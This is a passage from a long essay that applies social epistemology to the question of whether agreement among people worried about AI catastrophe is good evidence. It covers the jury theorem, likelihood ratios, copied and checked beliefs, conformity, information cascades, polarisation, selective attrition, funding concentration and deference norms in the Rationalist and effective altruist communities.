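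Independence can fail even among jurors who never speak to each other. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, argues that a majority of equally competent experts may not settle a question if they all rely on the same evidence. His example of evidence is the blood test for prostate cancer, which measures a protein that cancer usually raises but inflammation can raise too. If ten doctors look at the same high reading and inflammation caused it, they may all diagnose cancer, and their agreement will be no better evidence than one doctor's diagnosis.

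Dietrich (2008), in *The premises of Condorcet's jury theorem are not simultaneously justified*, objects more generally that no way of understanding the probabilities justifies both assumptions at once. Roughly, if we hold the jurors' shared evidence fixed, their remaining mistakes may well be independent, but the jurors aren't competent if that evidence is misleading. If we instead average over all the evidence they might have seen, they may be competent, but many of them will err together when the evidence is misleading, so their mistakes aren't independent.

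Lahno also points out that the theorem gives each juror a single probability of being right, whatever the juror says, whereas real experts' reliability varies with the answer they give. Someone who predicts a thunderstorm every day will never miss one, but the prediction is worthless. To judge how much evidence a person's "yes" provides, we need to know how often that person says yes when the correct answer is yes, and how often when it is no.

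### Ten believers, counted four ways

The first number divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. An outsider who learns that someone accepts a claim should multiply the odds of the claim by that person's ratio. A judge who is right 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, has a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, or 7/3. If ten independent judges of this quality all accept the claim, the outsider should multiply the odds by 7/3 ten times, or by about 4,800 in total. An outsider who first gave the claim a 3% chance should then give it a 99% chance.

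Suppose that only one of the ten made a judgement and the other nine copied it. The copiers would have said the same thing whether the claim was true or false, so each has a ratio of 1. The total stays at 2.3, and the outsider should raise their probability from 3% to about 7%.

Most real followers do something in between. Suppose each of the nine hears the claim from the first judge and checks it, accepting a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 60% of the time. This standard is lax, since most false claims pass, but each acceptance still has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Nine acceptances multiply the odds by about 38, and including the first judge's raises that to about 90. The outsider should now give the claim a 74% chance of being true, although all ten people got the claim from the same source.

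Five more people heard the claim, checked it the same way and rejected it, but nobody counted them because they never became members. A checker rejects a true claim 10% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, so each rejection divides the odds that the claim is true by 4, and five divide them by 1,024. Counting these rejections lowers the total from about 90 to about 0.09.

| Who has judged the claim | Odds multiply by | Outsider moves from 3% to |
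|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judges | about 4,800 | 99% |
| One judge and nine copiers | 2.3 | 7% |
| One judge and nine followers who check | about 90 | 74% |
| The same ten, and five who checked and left | about 0.09 | 0.3% |

Five of the fourteen people who checked the claim rejected it. We would expect five or six rejections if the claim were false, but only one or two if it were true. This explains the last result, which looks surprising because believers still outnumber rejecters by two to one.

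A shared origin therefore does little by itself to weaken agreement as evidence. Even if every Rationalist first met the argument about AI in Yudkowsky's essays, the believers' agreement could still justify a probability of 7%, 74% or 0.3%, depending on how well readers checked the argument and how many rejected it.

The percentages are invented, and the results are sensitive to them. If the followers accept 85% of false claims of this kind instead of 60%, nine of them and the first judge together multiply the odds by only about 4. Poor checking also makes the departures less informative, because each rejection then multiplies the odds by 2/3. The calculation also assumes that the nine checks are independent, given the truth. If all nine followers look for the same mistake in the same way, they will all find it or all miss it, so their checks count as one. The odds are then multiplied by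 3.5 in total, which brings the outsider to only about 10%.

It also matters why people left. Someone who stops going to a reading group because the others are tiresome hasn't rejected the argument by leaving. A count of Rationalists modelled on Barker's would have to record whether people had thought about the argument before they left.

### Followers who add something

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the standard argument against simply counting how many people hold a belief. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Because they hold the same opinions, the followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence to the guru's word, however many of them there are. He makes the same argument about rumours.

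Goldman's formal version compares two probabilities that the second person believes the claim, given that the first person does: one if the claim is true and one if it is false. If these are equal, the second person is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector" and adds no evidence once we have counted the first. Even a follower who adopts only 40% of a guru's opinions adds no evidence if he is as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones.

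A second believer adds evidence if he had some chance of noticing any mistake the guru made. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second believer may have reached the belief by a separate route, such as another experiment. Or he may have listened to the guru's reasons, thought of objections the guru never considered, and found that they fail. Many Rationalists would say that this is how they came to worry about AI. If they are right, they are the followers in the third row of the table.

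Outsiders usually can't tell which sort of follower they have met. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we may presume experts' opinions are independent. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. He also thought that numbers alone can mislead badly. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not advise a layperson to side with the creationists, who in his view depend more on their opinion leaders.

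One objection to Goldman is that scientists routinely depend on each other and benefit from it. Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that a large group can divide up the work and reach conclusions that no isolated member could have reached. Its members rely on results they haven't checked, so their beliefs aren't independent, yet we seem to have good reason to trust them. This is a fair defence of a field in which somebody has checked each part, but it supports a chain of reasoning about future machines only if some members have tested the step that everyone else takes on trust.

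Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's formal argument for his principle depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that Goldman's examples don't make the principle convincing. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain Coady's reasoning with a weather forecaster. If several sensible people believe that tomorrow will be cold only because a certain forecaster said so, they may know little about meteorology but still be good at judging forecasters, having noticed that this one is usually right. Their trust is evidence that the forecaster is reliable, and therefore indirect evidence that tomorrow will be cold.

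Coady is right about this, but the effect has an upper limit. Suppose the outsider thinks the first judge in the example is equally likely to be right 70% of the time or to be just tossing a coin. The judge's opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If nine careful people vouch for the judge, the ratio can rise towards 2.3, but no higher, because that is the ratio for someone who trusts the judge completely. Similarly, a thousand people who vouch for Yudkowsky can't make his opinion more informative than his own judgement is. They are also in a worse position than the forecaster's admirers, who can check the forecasts against the weather every day.

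Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, goes further and denies that we need any principle about dependence. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates her argument with an exam in which Beth and Chad give one answer to a logic problem, Anna gives another, and Chad has copied from Beth. For Lackey, whether Chad's agreement is evidence depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working, or made sure she was good at logic, it is evidence. If he parroted her, it is not, because he was being irrational. He is then not Anna's and Beth's equal as a thinker, and we would discount his answer even if he had parroted nobody in the room.

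Barnett replies that people can be rational, careful and causally separate, and their shared opinion can still carry no more weight than one person's. He imagines two methods for telling the sex of a chick, each 90% reliable. Dawn looks at how the bird moves its head, and a few million other people look at how it struts. Nobody ever misapplies a method. If Dawn says that a bird is female and the millions say that it is male, it is equally likely to be either. The millions haven't copied each other, but anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree.

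He therefore proposes asking whether we could have predicted the agreement. If we were certain that Chad would end up with Beth's answer, we learn nothing when he does. If he had a 50% chance of catching any mistake she made, his agreement is some evidence for her answer, because he might have disagreed. Some predictability is harmless, since two people who are each right five times out of six will both be right, and so agree, at least two-thirds of the time. A second opinion adds no evidence when agreement would have been just as likely if the claim were false.

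Barnett's account handles Lackey's best case well. If Chad looked into Beth's record and approved of it, his approval is the evidence. Even if he fell ill and missed the exam, we would have just as much reason to trust Beth.

Independent agreement is harder to establish than it sounds. If a thousand people in different towns read the same essay and find the same step persuasive, they may all be making the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence. Geoffrey Hinton's warning in 2023 was stronger evidence than one from another Berkeley blogger, because few people would have predicted it from a founder of the field. Until shortly before then, he had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

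### Beliefs that depend on where one studied

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream is no reason to doubt the structure. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*, and defenders of the Rationalists accuse critics of it with some justification. But a debunking argument needn't commit this fallacy, because it challenges only the believer's reasons for trusting the belief. If chemists had never tested the ring structure, Kekulé's dream would have been a bad reason to believe in it.

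The philosopher G. A. Cohen recalled that as a graduate student at Oxford he came to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which hold because of how the world is. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation mostly accepted the distinction, while students at Harvard, where its leading critic W. V. Quine taught, mostly rejected it. Both groups had heard the arguments on both sides. Cohen concluded that he would probably have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him, because being at Oxford is not a reason to believe anything about language, yet he still found the case for the distinction convincing.

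Roger White answered such worries in a 2010 paper, "You Just Believe That Because…". He argued that an account of what caused a belief usually gives little reason, by itself, to doubt it. If anything should trouble Cohen, it is that able people at Harvard considered the same question and reached the opposite conclusion. Cohen could have learned about that disagreement without knowing what caused either group's belief, and it would have troubled him just as much if he had reached his own view on a desert island.

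Katia Vavova's "Irrelevant Influences" (2018) gives a test for when the cause of a belief matters. We should become less confident to the extent that we have good independent reason to think we are mistaken, where "independent" means setting aside our own case for the belief. A medical student who would have believed in miasma if she had been born in 1700 has no such reason, because being born later gave her access to better evidence. She would have such a reason if she learned that her anatomy lecturer had been drunk all term.

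The programmer who moved to Berkeley would probably not worry about AI if she had moved to Denver instead. On White's account, she should ask whether people in Denver who know the arguments equally well reject them, or have just never heard them. On Vavova's, she should look for signs that people in her circle tend to be wrong about this kind of thing, such as a run of failed forecasts. If she finds neither informed disagreement nor signs of error, she can keep her belief.

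Critics may feel that this is too lenient on her. If her circle has also taught her whom to trust and what counts as a failed forecast, she may have to set aside so much that she has nothing left to judge with. Vavova accepts something like this. If we set aside everything we believe, we have no good reason to think that we are right or that we are mistaken. But Vavova thinks that we should revise our beliefs only when we have good reason to think that we are mistaken, since otherwise we would have to give up nearly all of them.

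This means the programmer can reasonably ignore Pinker's charge, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to agree with her. An outsider with no opinion of his own needs positive evidence that she would have noticed a mistake before her belief should persuade him. Without that evidence, he can reasonably ignore her belief.

### The skeptics' backgrounds

The same reasoning applies to people who doubt the danger. Anyone who knew Pinker's and Marcus's earlier work could have guessed their positions. Pinker has spent his career explaining the human mind as a product of natural selection, and someone with that training would likely see a hunger for power as a quirk of evolved animals. He also wrote *Enlightenment Now*, which argues against predictions of apocalypse. Marcus was criticizing neural networks long before anyone asked him whether they endangered humanity.

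However, a profession may predict a belief because it exposes people to the evidence. Nearly all lung specialists think that smoking causes cancer, and being able to predict this from their profession doesn't count against the belief. It is more useful to ask whether the profession would have taught its members the same thing if the danger were real. Pinker's training would lead him to say that machines needn't inherit the ambitions of a male ape whether or not instrumental convergence is true, so his saying it is little evidence either way. But a chip designer would have noticed if factories didn't take years to build, so her saying that they do is stronger evidence.

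Money is easier to assess, because researchers have measured its effect. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This is the kind of independent reason that Vavova asks for, since we can see that something is biasing the results without knowing anything about the drugs. It should make us cautious about an investor in AI companies who finds AI safe, and equally about a researcher whose salary depends on donors who find it dangerous. Money doesn't explain someone's view when he speaks against his own financial interest, as Coxon did when he gave up his stock options.

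If both sides are largely predictable, an outsider learns little from counting supporters. The most informative people are those who changed their minds in a direction that their job and friends made unlikely, such as skeptics who became alarmed and Rationalists who stopped worrying but kept all their Rationalist friends. Each side likes to mention the people who moved toward its view, and someone who hears about only one group has the problem in the last row of the table, where people are missing from the count.

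### Tucker's test and Miller's three conditions

We can rarely ask every expert in a field how they reached their view. In *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003), the philosopher Aviezer Tucker proposed treating a consensus as an event that needs explaining. He compares the hypothesis that the experts agree because they know something with rival hypotheses, such as that they share an interest or that somebody threatened them. Agreement is a fallible sign of knowledge if the rivals explain it less well.

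Tucker thinks the rival explanations tend to do badly when a consensus is uncoerced, large and "uniquely heterogeneous". Stalin's government coerced agreement among biologists, who risked the Gulag if they rejected Trofim Lysenko's theories. A group is uniquely heterogeneous when its members don't all share some other trait, such as an ideology, that could explain their agreement. Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment in which the patients have nothing relevant in common except the drug.

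Vridar's *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (2025) draws another rule of thumb from Tucker's book, that the dissenters should be similar enough to each other for an obvious bias to explain their dissent. The critics in the dispute over AI are far too varied to meet this condition. Pinker, Marcus, Andreessen, Gebru and Stock share no employer, politics or theory of intelligence, and several of them strongly dislike each other's views, so one shared bias probably doesn't explain their doubts. Even if the advocates turned out to be a very mixed group, then, an outsider couldn't dismiss the critics as a clique.

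Tucker's test can also give the wrong answer when several biases happen to favour the same conclusion. Miller's example is doctors' belief, for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had published what looked like a refutation of the theory that bacteria were responsible. Accepted physiology implied that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Drug companies profited from antacids that patients had to keep taking. These influences were largely independent and nobody coerced anyone, but they all favoured the wrong theory. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics. Miller adds, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, that the leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about God but all reject homosexuality, and that this agreement does nothing to show they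 are right. Tucker published a rebuttal in 2014.

Fear of AI could similarly come from different motives in different groups. Company founders may like to hear that their product is immensely powerful, academics may want grants, journalists may want readers, and some people may enjoy imagining the end of the world. The variety of believers isn't enough to rule this out, so Miller looks at the evidence as well as the people. He thinks knowledge is likely to be the best explanation of a consensus when the consensus meets three conditions, each a matter of degree.

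*Social calibration* requires that people who agree mean the same thing. At a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994, delegates from many countries signed a document on population that let each country interpret terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" for itself. By Miller's standard, their agreement was not a consensus that could be based on knowledge. A survey of P(doom) has the same fault if one person who says 10% means extinction by 2030 and another means a permanent loss of human control within the next few centuries.

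*Apparent consilience of evidence* requires that different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Miller says "apparent" because experts have no single accepted method for weighing one kind of evidence against another, so demanding proof that everything fits would be too strict. For AI, the evidence might include the argument from instrumental convergence, experiments on how trained models behave, and the record of past technologies. An outsider should check whether each of these could fail separately. If researchers count an experiment as worrying only because they already accept the argument about instrumental convergence, the experiment is not a separate line of evidence.

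*Social diversity* requires that the people who agree come from different backgrounds and have different interests. Miller defends it with a thought experiment. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and very different types of studies support them, but we then learn that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The evidence is just as consistent, but we no longer trust it. Jacob Stegenga, a philosopher of science, replies that stricter methods for assessing evidence could serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity can interfere with those methods. That may be true in medicine, where researchers have had decades to refine their methods. The study of AI risk is much younger, so outsiders have more reason to ask who funded the research.

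A consensus that fails these tests may still be right, as Miller says. We should also expect a few prominent dissenters even when the majority is right. Tucker requires complete agreement among the experts, but Miller calculates that if each of a hundred experts has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, there is about a 0.6% chance that all of them will accept it and about a 99% chance that at least ninety will.

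By these standards, agreement about AI counts for much only if the worried people mean roughly the same thing by "catastrophe", have more than one kind of reason to expect it, and have different employers, funders and friends. Somebody would also have to count the people with equally varied backgrounds who studied the same reasons and didn't become worried.

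## How small groups come to agree

A group can become nearly unanimous without indoctrination and without its members learning anything new about the subject. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have described several ways this happens, and each should leave different traces. In the AI risk community, there is decent evidence for two of them: people who already agree select each other, and newcomers defer to people they admire. The rest are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from laboratory experiments and computer models, not from studies of AI risk advocates.

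### Giving in to a majority

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who answered alone almost never got it wrong. Asch also sat each subject among six to eight actors, most of whom gave the same wrong answer before the subject's turn. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that his 123 subjects answered wrongly in 36.8% of these trials. The average across 44 close replications, mostly with male American students, was 25%.

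Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. The error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also asked political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power, and found a conformity rate of 38%. Intelligence didn't convincingly predict who would conform, so a community can't assume that its members' intelligence protects them from group pressure.

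Wanting to be right may not protect people from conformity either. In an earlier experiment with 90 people, which Franzen and Mader cite, a cash reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, because other people's answers look more useful when a question is hard and the answer matters a lot to you.

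Asch also found that subjects made about three-quarters fewer mistakes when one other person gave the right answer, and that they conformed much less when they wrote their answers privately. Many of them evidently knew the right answer and didn't say it. If conformity explains why advocates agree, they should report less worry in anonymous surveys than under their own names, and one respected dissenter should lead many others to voice doubts.

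In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) found the field more divided than an outsider might think. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked them not to defer to other people's opinions. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but McLean met more opposition to such views than expected. Pressure to conform may still affect a junior employee whose whole office is worried, but nobody seems to have compared what such people say in public and in private.

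### Information cascades

Asch's subjects went against good evidence in front of them. In an information cascade, by contrast, people copy earlier choices because copying is sensible. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the standard model in 1992, and Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested it with two urns in 1997.

One urn holds two light balls and one dark one, and the other holds two dark balls and one light one. The experimenter picks an urn at random. Each player in turn draws a ball from that urn, looks at it secretly, puts it back and guesses aloud which urn it came from.

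Suppose Ann draws a light ball and guesses the light urn. Ben also draws a light ball and agrees. Cara draws a dark ball, but she can work out that Ann and Ben both drew light ones, so the evidence favours the light urn by two balls to one and she guesses light too. Dev learns nothing from Cara's guess, because she would have said "light" whatever she had drawn. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position as Cara, and even the hundredth player will say "light" because of the first two balls.

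If players go by their own ball when their evidence is evenly balanced, the queue will settle on the wrong urn one time in five, no matter how long it is. If a hundred players showed each other their balls instead, the majority colour would indicate the wrong urn less than once in a thousand games. Anderson and Holt paid players for correct guesses, and cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds in which the early draws made one possible.

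A cascade should produce many believers who once had doubts of their own and set them aside. It should also be fragile, because it rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new public evidence can reverse it.

The cascade model fits the AI risk community only partly, because its members publish their reasons at length, and anyone who reads them can see the evidence behind their conclusions. But many people see only that an admired friend has left a good job to work on AI safety, or that someone clever has a P(doom) of 20%. A cascade could start among them, though nobody seems to have traced one.

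People can also exchange estimates freely and still go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. In *A potential problem with group epistemics*, quevivasbien illustrates this mistake with beliefs about advanced AI. Suppose five friends each put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. They all read the same essay, and each reasonably doubles the odds, which brings them to about 6%. Each then hears that the other four have become more worried, treats this as four new pieces of evidence, and doubles the odds four more times. All five are now at about 50%, because each has counted the same essay five times.

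This mistake is easy to make in a community where people like to share their P(doom)s, because the number alone doesn't show how much of it comes from other people's estimates.

### Whose estimate everyone hears

In an experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing other people's estimates affects a group's answers. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as what Switzerland's population density is, and let them answer each question five times. Some students could see the others' estimates between rounds. Their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become noticeably more accurate.

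Becker, Brackbill and Centola got a more encouraging result in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group that saw nobody's estimates. In the decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the average estimate became more accurate. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) explains that the most accurate people were the least sensitive to influence, so the others moved towards them. In the centralised networks, where everyone watched one person, the group tended to follow that person whether or not they were right.

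*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* describes a similar pattern in science. Researchers looked at published claims about how drugs affect genes, and treated the scientists who had written about each claim as a community. Claims from centralised communities were much less likely to replicate, because the experiments behind them weren't independent.

But centralisation can sometimes help. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. When a few people make absurdly high guesses, they pull the average up, and a group that listens to one ordinary member may do better. When the guesses are spread more evenly, decentralised influence works better. The experimenters could look up the numerical answers to all these questions, which makes them very different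 from P(doom).

If this kind of influence explained the advocates' agreement, we would expect their estimates to cluster, probably around Yudkowsky's. Prominent advocates' estimates haven't clustered much. Yudkowsky considers catastrophe nearly certain if companies keep building such systems, while Hinton and Alexander both put it well below 50%. Ordinary members may have moved closer to one another, but we would need their estimates from several years to know.

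### Discussion among people who already lean the same way

Discussion can also make a group more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited about sixty people from liberal Boulder, Colorado, and conservative Colorado Springs. Ten small groups, each from a single city, discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Everyone recorded their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups became more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and within each group people's opinions became more alike.

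Psychologists call this group polarisation, and they usually explain it in two ways. People who lean one way mostly know arguments for that side, so when they talk to each other, everyone hears new arguments for what they already thought. People also like to hold the opinions their group admires, so when they discover that others hold a stronger version of their view, they move towards it.

It's reasonable to change your mind after hearing several good arguments, but it's a mistake to forget that your friends were unlikely to give you the arguments on the other side. Arguments can't fully explain the effect, though, because it also appears when people exchange hardly any information.

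The programmer's weekly discussion in Berkeley, where most people are already worried about AI, is a likely place for polarisation. If the group polarises, its average P(doom) should rise slowly even in months when nothing has changed in AI, and the average in a similar group of skeptics should slowly fall. This would be easy to measure, but no reading group has reported doing so.

### Giving up on an idea too soon

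Scientists can agree too early even if they are honest and share all their data. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2007 with a computer simulation based on a model by two economists. For example, doctors might have a choice between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know it. Each doctor uses whichever looks better so far and tells certain colleagues the results. If the first few patients on the new treatment happen to do badly and every doctor hears about it, the doctors may all return to the old one, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

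If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, the bad news spreads slowly, and a few doctors keep using the new treatment long enough to notice that it works. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections reached the right answer more often but took longer. The long neglect of the bacterial theory of ulcers looks like a real example.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that the result depends on the model's settings. Fewer connections help mainly when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, little data and only a small difference between the options. With more scientists or more data, sharing everything works fine.

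The early study of AI risk, with a few dozen people and almost no data, looks like one of the hard cases. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) discusses models in which people also want to agree with their colleagues. In one, when everyone is connected to a single central person, people's statements are an especially poor guide to what they have seen. But the same paper finds that some conclusions of earlier models depend on how the modeller sets them up. Simulations like these show that a process could happen, but they can't establish whether it happened in Berkeley.

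The closest thing to an example is the choice of research topics. Many young researchers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who calls this surge "misguided" and blames the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Even if he is right, these researchers have agreed on what to study, which is different from agreeing that AI is dangerous. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its interpretability work, so the field can still change its priorities.

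### Agreement without changing anyone's mind

A long argument can filter out the people who doubt it, much as the Unification Church's workshops did. Suppose an argument has five steps, and at each one 30% of the remaining readers find it weak and stop reading. Of a thousand people who begin, about 170 will finish, all of them convinced. They can truthfully say that everyone who has studied the whole argument accepts it, and that the critics haven't finished it. But this agreement isn't a sign that the argument is good, because the same thing would happen with a bad one.

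A recent survey's results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts about their views and their familiarity with AI safety concepts. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts. The paper concludes that advocates should explain the concepts better, which would help if these experts are unconcerned because they don't know them. But perhaps they read a little and stopped because they were unconvinced, in which case more explanation won't change much. A single survey can't show whether reading about AI safety causes worry or results from it.

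A group can also change because people leave it. Yudkowsky described how in a 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, about why some cults become more fanatical after a prophecy fails. Psychologists usually say that people who have given up a great deal for a belief can't bear to admit it was wrong. Yudkowsky proposed a simpler explanation. When a group suffers a shock, the members with the most doubts leave first, so those who remain are more devout on average, just as the atoms left in a trap are colder on average after the most energetic ones escape. A commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example* points out that the political scientist Russell Hardin had proposed the mechanism earlier.

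Suppose ten members of a group have P(doom)s of 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average is 28%. If the four least worried members get bored and leave, the average rises to about 42%, though nobody has become more worried. The two people at 20%, who used to be in the middle, are now the group's skeptics. They have lost the people who used to back them up in arguments, so they may well leave next.

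If selection explains the agreement, former members will be less worried about AI catastrophe than current ones, and individual members' views will change less than the group's average. Nobody has checked this by following people who left the Rationalists, as Barker did with the Unification Church.

### Forums, prizes, grants and jobs

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of recruitment into AI safety. It argues that several overlapping communities have merged into one, which sustains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and chooses a career to match. The student later notices that the community that influenced these decisions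 is also shaping what companies and governments think about AI.

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, gave more detail in "AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed", an episode of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*. Recruits tend to come from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They read the same few books. The career site 80,000 Hours lists jobs that its staff think could reduce the risk, now including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest". For years she has also met people who wear effective altruist merchandise but say they don't really consider themselves effective altruists and just like the community.

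So some people join for companionship, not because they already agree. If they later come to share the group's beliefs, conformity or polarisation would be a better explanation than selection. Money also draws in people with no prior commitment. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that the Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed, paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and that the professors saw the money as just another grant.

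This kind of research can show how people enter a field, but not how many change their minds after they arrive. Ahmed is also a critic of the field, and her paper appeared in a journal issue whose contributors reviewed each other's work, according to one of its editors. Critics object to a very similar practice among AI safety researchers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes from the study that, because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, it should have to document its research and share it publicly so that outsiders can challenge it.

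Funding is very concentrated. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Coefficient Giving also funds Transformer, which makes the magazine's criticism more credible. People often hire those they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was building a new team, told Transformer that someone he already knows is "just so much easier" than a stranger he would have to vet. Researchers who want to join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, must first earn the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment for a living.

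Some employers openly select for belief. A 2026 post on the EA Forum's *AI safety* page lists "mission alignment" among the qualities that organisations most want in new staff. When three people left a research organisation to start a project that could speed up AI, casebash argued in *casebash's shortform* that such organisations need to be more careful about whom they hire. This is understandable, as a cancer charity also prefers staff who share its aims. But it means that when nearly everyone at an AI safety organisation is worried about AI, their agreement is mostly evidence of its hiring policy.

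Selection at AI companies may work the other way. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its dangers. If so, employees are more worried than their published papers suggest.

Funders have sometimes paid for disagreement too. The Future Fund (2022) offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its basic assumptions about AI, though it collapsed soon afterwards along with Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Open Philanthropy received 135 entries in a similar contest, and one winning essay argued that there is less than a 1% chance that AI systems will, by default, learn to fake good behaviour during training. A funder that wanted only agreement wouldn't have given that essay a prize. But a prize is a single payment, so a skeptic who wants to spend ten years showing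 that the danger is small still has to find an employer.

Even co-authorship is hard to interpret. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on AI safety or on AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias. It found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, with ethics researchers keeping to themselves nearly as much as safety researchers did. This may partly reflect ordinary specialization, since heart surgeons also rarely write papers with dermatologists. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that touched on both fields. The study also sorted papers partly by keyword, so many of its "safety" researchers may never have worried about extinction.

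### Deference and independent impressions

Effective altruists have worried for years that they defer to each other too much. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Deference Culture in EA* (2022) traces the habit to the movement's beginnings. Many members started by following GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and deferring to full-time researchers made sense. But the post also describes frequent encounters with highly involved members who still defer on which cause to work on and what career to choose, without having looked into either.

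*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, written for people who introduce newcomers to the subject, describes a worse problem. Some newcomers are confused by the arguments but "walk away regardless believing the conclusions". They are much like the copiers, whose agreement adds no evidence. These are insiders' impressions rather than counts, but insiders have little reason to invent embarrassing facts about their own recruits.

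Some members try to solve this by stating their *independent impressions*. *Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) defines these as what you would believe if you ignored the fact that other people hold their views, though you may still use their reasons if you know them. Your *all-things-considered belief* also takes into account what others think and how much you trust them. Aird tries to keep track of both and recommends that others do the same.

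Suppose a woman's own reading suggests a 5% chance of catastrophe, but she settles on 15% because several friends she respects say 30%. If she tells people only "15%", they will count her as another fairly worried person, even though most of her worry came from people they may already have counted. If she says "5% on my own reading, 15% once I defer to my friends", they can count only the 5% as her own judgment. With the urns, this would amount to showing her ball as well as her guess. If enough people do this, cascades and double counting become much less likely.

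The habit doesn't help much against selection or one-sided discussion. If she has heard arguments only from worried people, her 5% may already be too high, and she can't correct for objections she has never heard. It is also hard to ignore your friends' opinions while judging an argument. Still, few other communities ask their members to say how much of a belief they borrowed, and Pinker's side could benefit from doing the same.

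The training programmes could show how much the community changes people. Applications to MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, have grown roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. MATS could ask every applicant for a P(doom), then ask them all again a year later, including those it turned down. If only the people who got in became more worried, neither selection nor news about AI would easily explain the change. The next question would be whether they had learned something there or just absorbed the opinions of the people around them.

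## How the community handles dissent and failed predictions

Rationalists and effective altruists do most of their arguing on public forums that keep old posts, so outsiders can check how members have behaved without spending a year observing recruits. They can see whether critics get a hearing and an answer, whether members disagree about central points, whether members ever change their minds, and what they do when a prediction fails.

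### Longino's norms and Yudkowsky's

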